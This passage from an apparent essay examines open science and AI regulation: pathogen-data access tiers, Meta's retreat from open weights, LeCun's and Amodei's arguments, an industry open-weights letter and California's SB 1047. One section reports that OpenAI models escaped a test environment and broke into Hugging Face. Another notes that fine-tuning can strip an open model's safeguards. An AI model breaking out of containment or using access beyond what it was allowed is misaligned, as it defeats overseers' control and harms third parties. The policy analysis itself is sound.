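A critic could still object that a company decided which hazard to study and which results to make public. Callender had the same worry about research funded by the tobacco industry. Microsoft also has an interest in AI for biology, so it suits the company to report a danger that software updates can fix. Members of the team were open about wanting to prevent a backlash. Wittmann said that offering a solution helps to avoid "a knee-jerk reaction" against the design tools, and Beal's biggest worry was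 that people would overreact and try "to shut everything down".

Outside review and access to the data partly address this concern. Peer reviewers could reject claims that the evidence didn't support, and a scientist who suspects that the repairs are worse than reported can apply for the data and test them. The team's own follow-up, which described how the software could become useless, also counts against the suspicion that it wanted only to reassure. These checks work well for the study Microsoft did, but they can't cover studies it didn't do. Covering those requires somebody outside the company to choose some of the questions or decide in advance which materials are dangerous.

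### A proposal for public rules on biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could teach an AI model to do something dangerous. The restrictions would apply before developers train a model, unlike limits on what a finished model will answer, such as the limits on biology questions in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

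A companion paper explains the reasoning. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point to two biological AI models whose developers left out certain data on viruses. Both models did markedly worse on tasks that involved such viruses. When some of the paper's authors trained one of the models further on data of the missing kind, it improved. A developer who omits dangerous data therefore gains limited protection if anyone who downloads the model can find the data elsewhere. The paper sorts data into five levels:

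| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Worrying properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Worrying properties of viruses likely to infect people |
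| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms |

For the most sensitive data, scientists would run their code in a secure computing environment, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers already use patient records this way. The levels are provisional because they are based on the assumption that a model learns mainly what its data directly describe. If models become able to infer dangerous properties from harmless data, the scheme will need revision, as its authors acknowledge.

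Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the abstract in *Science*, they had endorsed an earlier appeal for a system of data access control to keep AI out of bioweapons development. Four of the *Science* proposal's authors had joined that appeal. It came from a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says the meeting produced 27 such appeals, each of which needed the support of at least a tenth of those attending. The number therefore shows substantial support among scientists for limits on data, but not that 100 researchers approve of the framework's five levels.

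Public rules would take the decision about what is hazardous away from companies, and they would also bind professors. They would give governments a power that Condorcet would have distrusted, since a government could classify data to avoid embarrassment. The proposal calls for narrow restrictions that governments would reassess regularly and lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. That exception depends on officials recognising an outbreak early. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first days of the last pandemic, when scientists needed data on a virus that nobody had yet classified.

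## Meta and the open-science case against restrictions on open models

Microsoft's team could require people to apply for access to its riskiest files because it had never posted them online. A company that posts a model's weights permanently gives up that option. Many supporters of open weights accept this loss of control for the sake of open science, and they describe limits on release as an attack on science.

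In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model. It published a paper and a small version but held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of any. Some academics had complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have, and others suspected a publicity stunt. Two researchers from Brown University released their own copy in August, so the delay kept a model of this kind from the public for six months at most.

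GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and critics of AI companies still cite it as a false alarm. But a nine-month delay in releasing the full model is a small drawback if the same caution would catch a model that really was dangerous.

### Meta's open years

Meta, Facebook's owner, later became the best-known American defender of open models. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), joined the company in 2013 to launch the laboratory that became Facebook AI Research (FAIR), according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He held both the university and company posts for the next twelve years. FAIR published its papers and gave away tools such as PyTorch, a software library that many university researchers use to build neural networks.

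In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, for non-commercial use. Researchers had to apply for the weights, but within days somebody leaked them on the web forum 4chan, as Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* recounts. The leak irreversibly turned managed access into open access. Stanford researchers soon used LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca, and researchers from Stanford and Berkeley used it to build another called Vicuna, according to *얀 르쿤 “AI가 인류 멸종시킨다고? 천만에, 완벽한 대안 있다*, a 2023 article in the South Korean newspaper 중앙일보.

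Meta's leaders then debated every week whether to release the next version openly. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued for release until Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed. Although a scientist had helped persuade him, the decision was Zuckerberg's, and he could reverse it for later models.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence. Most businesses could use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a rival language model. Meta later relaxed the rule on output, but it withheld the licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that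 term, disagreed because its definition rules out limits on who may use a program and for what purpose.

In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, with over 50 founding members, to promote "open science and open technologies". Its members included NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN, Yale, Berkeley and the University of Tokyo. With these members, the two companies could present openness as a cause shared by science and business. Wai Chee Dimock, writing in Scientific American, thought the companies should first apply openness to their own conduct. She noted that within a day of the launch Meta had announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. She also thought that Llama, which anyone could inspect, might prove less unsafe than OpenAI's closed models.

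Zuckerberg explained the business reasons in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. If outside developers adopted Llama as a standard, they would also improve it and make it cheaper to run. And because Meta didn't sell access to its models, giving them away wouldn't reduce its revenue the way it would reduce OpenAI's. He also argued that openness was good for the world, and he may well have believed it. But his revenue argument would no longer hold if Meta ever wanted to sell access to a model.

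### What open weights let a scientist check

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the paper that Google's lawyers edited in 2020, depended on the open release of GPT-2. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities used the model to test whether language models memorise private text. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages, then used the probabilities the model assigned to each word to pick out passages it seemed to have memorised. They selected 1,800 of these and confirmed that 604 were copies of training text.

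The authors could do most of this on their own computers without asking anyone's permission. They needed OpenAI's help for the last step, checking the text against GPT-2's training data, because OpenAI had released the model's weights but not the data. They first searched the web for matching text, and then OpenAI let them run limited searches of the data itself. A company that disliked the research question could have refused that access.

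What outsiders can check depends on how much a company shares:

| Question | Access through a chatbot | Open weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model answer a given question? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can another team repeat the test next year on the same model? | Only if the company keeps it available | Yes | Yes |
| What happens inside the model while it answers? | No | Partly | Partly |
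| How much retraining removes its safeguards? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Had the model seen the test questions in training? | No | Only from indirect signs | Yes |
| Would the same recipe produce the same kind of model again? | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Open weights are very useful for studying a finished model but much less useful for finding out how it came to be that way. Even studying a finished model is harder than the word "open" suggests. A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code and see what each line does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, so scientists have to run experiments on them.

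A company or public body could let scientists who need a dangerous model's weights experiment on them under managed access, much as Microsoft's team arranged for its toxin data. The scientists could answer the same questions without the weights being released to everyone. But people without an affiliation would again struggle to get access, and a company that ran the scheme itself could turn away its critics. Open release avoids both problems, which is the best scientific argument for it, but this doesn't show that every model is safe to release.

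### Meta's retreat and Stanford's appeal to universities

By 2025 Meta had become less interested in research of this kind. Former employees said FAIR was "dying a slow death" as the company favoured commercial teams, according to Fortune (2025). More than half of the people who wrote the original Llama paper had left within months of its publication. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and it also reportedly tightened its review of FAIR's papers. LeCun told the Korean broadcaster SBS, in an interview published as *진짜 혁명은 아직 오지도 않았다*, that the laboratory's work had recently become more applied.

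LeCun left Meta in November. By his account, Zuckerberg had supported his research, but in 2025 Meta's AI organisation turned to catching up with rival language models under leaders who thought larger models would produce human-level intelligence. LeCun publicly rejected that belief. He also thought his ideas suited industrial customers, whom Meta doesn't serve, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

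Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. At a conference that June, the journalist Steven Levy told LeCun that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for open models, and LeCun joked that it was still "carrying the PyTorch". In August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights. It was deciding model by model, as it had every right to do as a business, rather than treating openness as a principle.

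The professors of 1915 meant academic freedom to survive even if a university's trustees changed their minds. Openness at Meta had no such protection. University projects built on Llama could keep using the weights they already had, but they had no claim to the next model.

Four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI drew a similar lesson in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning argued that modern AI grew out of shared algorithms, datasets and software, much of it from universities, and that companies were now pulling back from sharing. They found this understandable, since models are expensive and being first is profitable, but thought universities should take over because they have no shareholders to satisfy.

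They acknowledged that universities are badly placed to do this. Universities lack computing power, data and software engineers, while Meta had reportedly offered some researchers packages of $100 million or more. They proposed research centres at universities on several continents that would share staff, data and computers. They have an interest too, because institutes like theirs would presumably run such centres, but their interest is in doing open research, not in selling a product that benefits from the argument. They didn't discuss what a university should do with a model that is too dangerous to share.

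### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and still a professor at NYU, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). AMI Labs builds "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia, Observer reported. LeCun also advises Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's attempt to train a large model on data that stays with the countries or companies that own it, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026).

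Yann LeCun thinks today's AI isn't capable enough to justify the fears about it. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that apart from mathematics and software development, AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports his view that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a system that suddenly takes control of humanity is science fiction. He considers AI development safer than building jet aircraft, provided it follows proper safety standards.

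Yann LeCun attributes recent accidents with AI agents to poor design. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

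LeCun also makes a political argument. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If two or three American companies and a few Chinese ones make all the assistants, he told SBS, they will shape what everyone else reads, at a cost to cultural diversity and democracy. With open models, a country or a university can build its own assistant. Wilholt's political argument for research freedom starts from the same concern that powerful actors could control the knowledge citizens depend on. LeCun has also argued that openness is the safest course, according to Antena 3's *Este un dezastru*, a Romanian account of his interview with The New York Times.

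LeCun therefore regards restrictions as an attempt to control knowledge, and he often compares them with early resistance to the printing press. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he called the bans medieval when the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026. In a November post that NDTV reproduced, he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. LeCun likened this to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic script and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism".

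LeCun's answer about fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model, works better for closed models than for open ones. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can train it to accept dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The printing press is also an imperfect comparison, because a book can only explain how to break in somewhere, while a model skilled with software can itself break into other people's computers. LeCun himself excludes software development from his claim that AI only repeats what people know. NDTV adds that the Ottoman story is also complicated, since printers in Aleppo were using Arabic type in 1706 and historians have questioned some accounts of the earlier prohibitions.

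His explanation of the Hugging Face break-in may be right and still count against open release. If OpenAI, with all its money, can't build a secure test environment, many of the people who download an equally capable model won't be able to either. His reassurance that current systems are too limited to be dangerous doesn't extend to the systems he hopes to build, which he told an audience in June might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". He would presumably say that better engineering will keep those safe too, but then his argument would depend on the engineering, which outsiders should be able to check, rather than on the systems' limits.

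### Amodei's reply

Months before LeCun's November post, Amodei answered the accusation that he wanted a ban, writing in a July 2026 company statement that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to the summary in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than American ones, and that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the large-scale use of one company's model to train another's. According to NDTV, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

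His main worry about open models is control. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company can monitor or change a closed model, or cut off a user, whereas a model released without such controls is "entirely out of your hands". At the same hearing, he said open source was beneficial in most of science and the open models of the day posed fairly limited risks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full while he still worked there. This record doesn't fit the claim that he has wanted open models banned since 2019.

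Critics can make a better case from the rules Amodei does support. According to *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, he has called for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Above a certain level of capability, such a rule could work as a ban on open release, even if it didn't mention open weights and nobody had advocated a ban. If testers assume that users can strip out an open model's safeguards, they may fail it where they would pass a closed model with the same abilities. Amodei could reply that the test is right to treat the two differently because the open model is more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he called it a false choice to set regulation, with its risk of regulatory capture, against wide distribution through open models.

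The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 experts, supports part of each man's argument. According to NDTV's summary, open weights encourage research and competition and let people run models locally, but they also make safeguards easier to remove and misuse harder to trace. On prominent tests, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A limit on releasing American weights would therefore help only for a limited time unless developers in other countries also observed it.

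A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose a company can release a model's weights today or test it for nine more months first. There is a chance *q* that the model is dangerous, and the tests would reveal the danger with probability *d*. Let *b* be the benefit of one month's open access to a safe model, and *H* the net harm from releasing a dangerous one. If the tests find a danger, the company keeps the weights. Leaving aside any harm that a delay merely postpones, waiting is better when

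*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × 9*b*

If *q* is 1 percent and *d* is one half, waiting is better only if the harm exceeds about 1,780 months of benefit, or nearly 150 years. If *q* is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 162 months, or thirteen and a half years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who value science equally can reasonably disagree about whether to wait, if one shares LeCun's low estimate of the danger and the other shares Amodei's fear of biological attacks. Managed access would also reduce the benefit lost by waiting, because scientists could work with the model during the nine months.

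### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). A week after the announcement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the software company Palantir and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter didn't mention China or Moonshot. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

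The signatories argue that open-source software succeeded because anyone could study and improve it, and that open weights can do the same for AI. They say open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from being tied to a single supplier. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, which Willison found surprising. Meta signed, although it had restricted distillation in its Llama 2 licence.

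The 2026 letter mentions universities by name once, in a list of organisations that "can build on advanced models without training one from scratch", where they are customers who save money. The signatories come closer to open science when they say that a broad community of researchers can examine open models, find flaws and develop safeguards. But they don't promise the training data or code that much of this work would require, and they never mention academic freedom. No university signed. Most signatories are businesses, though a few are nonprofits, such as the research group EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. In 2023, by contrast, Meta and IBM recruited universities and public agencies to the AI Alliance. The organisers of the 2026 letter were more candid in that they made an economic argument and gathered mostly business signatures for it.

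The signatories also openly acknowledge the main objection, which is that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that prohibition is the wrong response because closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and because having only a few closed models would concentrate the risk. This shows that closed models aren't automatically safe, but not that open release is safer at every level of capability. By calling restrictions "premature", the signatories seem to allow that some might be justified later, but they don't describe the model or the evidence that would change their minds.

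Several signatories keep their best models to themselves. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend although both offer mostly closed models. The signatories ask the government not to restrict release, but they don't promise to release anything themselves. Open science would require more than that. They want commercial liberty, which includes the freedom to keep a model secret as well as to give it away. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter, and its chief scientist could sign the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* within days, without outright contradiction, though it would be hard to pace a technology whose strongest versions anyone could download.

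### Can an argument made from interest be sound?

Companies' positions on open weights tend to follow their revenue, as Axios pointed out. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when people run more models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce their profits. Since at least November 2025, when he still worked for Meta, LeCun has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. After Anthropic warned of a cyberattack carried out with AI, he told Senator Chris Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's supporters could make a similar charge against LeCun, since Meta was then giving models away and Nvidia has invested in his new company.

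These suspicions matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that open weights make the public safer. She estimates that a chipmaker, which sells chips either way, would sign a letter supporting open weights with probability 95 percent if they do and 90 percent if they don't. Its signature should raise her estimate from 50 percent to only 51. If she then hears the same opinion from someone who would lose money by it, and who would give it with probability 50 percent if it were true and 10 percent if it were false, that opinion alone would raise her estimate from 50 to 83 percent.

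OpenAI and Google signed even though open models compete with theirs. Their support is weaker evidence than that suggests, because they gave up little by signing and had other reasons to do so. OpenAI offers some open models itself, and the White House adviser David Sacks had publicly advocated open weights. LeCun is more persuasive because he argued for openness inside Meta before Zuckerberg had decided, and he has kept the same view since he left. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

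Unlike testimony, an argument has premises that a listener can check herself. It is true that closed models can go wrong, no matter who says it, and OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. That incident also gives some support to the claim that defenders need capable models. Axios reported that in July, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, the commercial closed models refused on security grounds, and it used open models that it could run itself. Nvidia has an interest in telling this story, but the story is still relevant. Those who prefer managed access have to explain how a victim would get help that fast. One way would be to approve security teams before an attack.

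The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, its developers publish a repair, and most users want to install it. But a user who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards doesn't want a repair that restores them. Outside experts can find dangers in a released model faster than its developer could alone, but once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model. This hardly matters for a model no more capable than those anyone can already download, and banning it would deprive scientists of something useful while attackers turned to Kimi K3. The signatories' case holds up to about that level of capability. For a more capable model, they would need evidence of what it can do, which the developer usually holds.

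Merton thought that checking by other experts kept scientists honest, whatever their motives. A company can submit to such checks by letting independent testers examine a model before releasing its weights and by publishing their findings. Others would then have less need to guess at the company's motives. The signatories propose testing and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as benefits of openness rather than conditions of release.

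The letter's claim also fails the condition that the freedom should belong to the researchers. A Google scientist who wanted to post the weights of the company's best model could not do so, whatever the government decided. A professor who studies how models fail has a much better claim, because she can say that a restriction would stop her work and that she gains nothing from chip sales. If a government restricts the release of a model's weights, it should arrange another way for scientists like her to study the model.

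## Professors and companies in the fight over California's SB 1047

A professor who needs a model's weights for her research has a different claim from a company that wants to release them. In 2024, professors and companies campaigned side by side against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February. It passed the state Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 at the end of August, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

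Opponents of AI laws had cited harm to universities before SB 1047. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI models, told the European Parliament in an open letter that its planned rules could limit academic freedom. Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic opponent of SB 1047, didn't use that phrase, but she argued that the bill would badly damage university research even though it was meant for companies.

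### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million would only have moved with inflation. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Some made-up cases show whom this would have reached:

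| Who does what | Developer's duties under the bill |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $150 million | All of them |
| A company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $90 million | None, because the cost is too low |
| A startup fine-tunes a covered model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations for $30 million | All of them |
| A professor fine-tunes a covered model for $50,000 | None |
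| A student runs experiments on a covered model she has downloaded | None |
| Stanford, a private university, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $150 million | All of them |
| The University of California, a public one, does the same | Probably none, because the bill seems to apply only to nongovernmental bodies |

Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from conduct by the model, with little human oversight, that would be a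 crime if a person did it, or something equally grave. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count. If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an outside audit every year.

If a violation harmed people or property, or put the public in imminent danger, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computation costs, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

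The original developer was also supposed to take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified. The definition of these copies included those fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, so read literally, it left out cheaper fine-tuning. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, because they required developers to explain how they would test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. Still, the bill did not make clear whether a company was responsible for a professor's $50,000 experiment.

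The bill would also have given academics some benefits. Two AI academics would have sat on the nine-member board that approved the detailed rules, and no board member could have had a financial interest in a regulated company. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California, but only if the legislature provided the money.

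### The harm to university research

On 6 August 2024 Li, a Stanford professor, published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* in Fortune. She predicted that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She was writing about an earlier version of the bill, so any mismatch between her claims and the final text isn't necessarily her mistake. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the Assembly had since amended the bill substantially, although they still objected to it.

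Her most memorable objection was to the "kill switch". She wrote that developers will hesitate to write code and collaborate if they fear that somebody will delete the programs they download and build on. The shutdown requirement in the final text covered only the copies a developer controlled, so nobody would have deleted a model from a university's own computers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers, but only those who used enough computing power to train a covered model, which no student does.

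The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies that release their code can't track what other people change or make sure that an off switch still works. He thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain a significant burden. Since the final text didn't require developers to switch off copies outside their control, most of that burden would have come from the duty of care.

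Li also wrote that the bill would hold original developers liable for misuse, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" can't predict every use of their models. The bill would have required reasonable care from developers who spend $100 million on training, which budding coders don't do, and reasonable care doesn't require foreseeing every use.

She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold but feared universities would cross it if governments invested more in their research. That could have happened at Stanford, though probably not at the University of California. It is also unclear why applying the bill to universities that crossed the threshold would be wrong. A model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whoever trained it, and professors already follow safety rules in biology and chemistry laboratories.

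Li's best argument was about access to models. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and she asked how universities could train these students without "the proper models and data". The bill didn't forbid open weights, but it gave companies a reason to keep their models closed, because they would be responsible for what others did with a model they couldn't take back. In a joint letter, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and other groups conceded that the bill would ban no existing open model, but said it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. They added that research on the inner workings and safety of models had relied on open ones.

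The loss to universities would have depended on how many companies stopped releasing their largest models, and nobody had good evidence about that. Older and smaller models would have stayed available. Universities' access to the largest models was not guaranteed even without the bill. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026, although SB 1047 never became law. The bill's drafters could have addressed Li's objection by requiring developers who withheld a model's weights on safety grounds to give qualified researchers managed access. CalCompute would have offered scientists computing power but not access to other developers' models.

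Researchers at seven University of California campuses, from professors to graduate students, signed a statement against the bill, as did students and postdoctoral researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, quotes parts of it. The signatories called their perspective "researcher-centric". They expected companies to release fewer open models under the bill and thought its exceptions for open weights were insufficient. They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and said the bill would harm the economy for hypothetical benefits.

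The complaint about forecasting has some merit, since the bill asked companies to judge a risk that nobody knew how to measure well. But the difficulty of measuring a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. The signatories' own prediction that the bill would "hamper economic dynamism" was probably no easier to test than a forecast of that risk.

### Where the professors and the companies agreed

Businesses made many of the same points. CalChamber objected that the standards were vague, that developers would be liable for uses they couldn't foresee, and that the bill would deter open-source development. Y Combinator, an investor in startups, organised a letter with more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals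 for regulating AI but SB 1047 wasn't one of them. Wiener called the bill "a light touch, basic safety bill".

Several business groups drew on the universities' arguments. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* quoted the bill's stated aim of keeping AI accessible to academic researchers and startups, and argued that the bill would do the opposite. Meta and IBM founded the alliance, and Berkeley was a member. The alliance later warned of greater reliance on proprietary systems, a concern close to Li's worry about students. When eight trade and policy groups asked Newsom for a veto, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cited the opposition of "national AI leaders". Another *Open Letter* to the governor opened by praising California's academic research but predicted losses in open-source development, investment and small business.

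Li and the companies wanted different alternatives to the bill. She called for heavy public investment in university research and offered to help Wiener write a better law, while the companies mainly wanted less liability and fewer duties. Guaranteed access for researchers would have met her strongest objection but would not have helped a firm worried about lawsuits. Firms would have been safer if the legislature had removed the liability, but none would have had to share a model with a university.

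The professors relied on released models for their own work, so they defended the companies' freedom to release them. This is a legitimate reason to oppose a bill, but it made the professors' case depend on the companies' willingness to keep giving models away.

### Professors and employees who supported the bill

The day after Li's article appeared, four professors wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it wouldn't require companies to get a licence from an agency before training a model. Bengio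 also answered Li in a Fortune article (2024), arguing that the bill would encourage research on AI safety.

About 80 academics later signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which addressed the argument from open science. The signatories wrote that many of them worked with open models every day and that such models make certain kinds of research easier. But they added that researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a project's risks outweigh its benefits, and that the same might become true of releasing some AI models. They thought companies should still decide what to release, provided they bore some of the cost if a release went badly wrong.

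The signatories also replied to the complaint that the science was immature. Leading developers had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any they couldn't make safe enough. The signatories argued that if companies could do this voluntarily, the law could require it. A company might answer that it can promise to try its best with a poor test but shouldn't face penalties for the result. The bill partly met this objection, because a court would have considered how a developer's precautions compared with those of its rivals.

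The supporters simplified the bill too, and their summary understated a developer's legal exposure. They wrote that a developer could be liable for damages only if it had been careless and a catastrophe had occurred, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But the Attorney General could seek a penalty when a violation caused much smaller harm to people or property, or ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred.

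More than two dozen of the supporters worked or studied at Berkeley, and others came from San Diego, Santa Cruz and Stanford. All four universities therefore had researchers on both sides, and neither side had a strong claim to speak for academic AI research. Supporters had professional interests too, since some studied AI safety and the bill would have increased demand for that work.

The companies didn't all agree either. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, although several of their employers opposed it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the bill's supporters. Anthropic's final position, after the amendments, was that the bill was good on balance. It already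 tested its models for dangerous abilities, so it would probably have had to change less than some rivals. That could explain its support, but so could a belief that the risks were real.

### The veto

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He gave no weight to harm to universities and didn't mention open-source models. He praised California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom" in explaining the industry's success, but he didn't say that the bill threatened that freedom.

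Li had also called the threshold arbitrary, but she feared that it would one day reach universities. If a legislature acted on Newsom's objection by regulating small, dangerous models, the law would reach universities much sooner, because a university laboratory that can't afford a $100 million model can still train a small one on virus data.

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose better rules, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead the group. She led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. Several of these ideas resemble parts of the bill that Li had opposed,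 and the legislature drew on the report for SB 53 later that year. Her work on the report is evidence against the suspicion that she wanted no regulation.

### Li's company and the idea of regulatory capture

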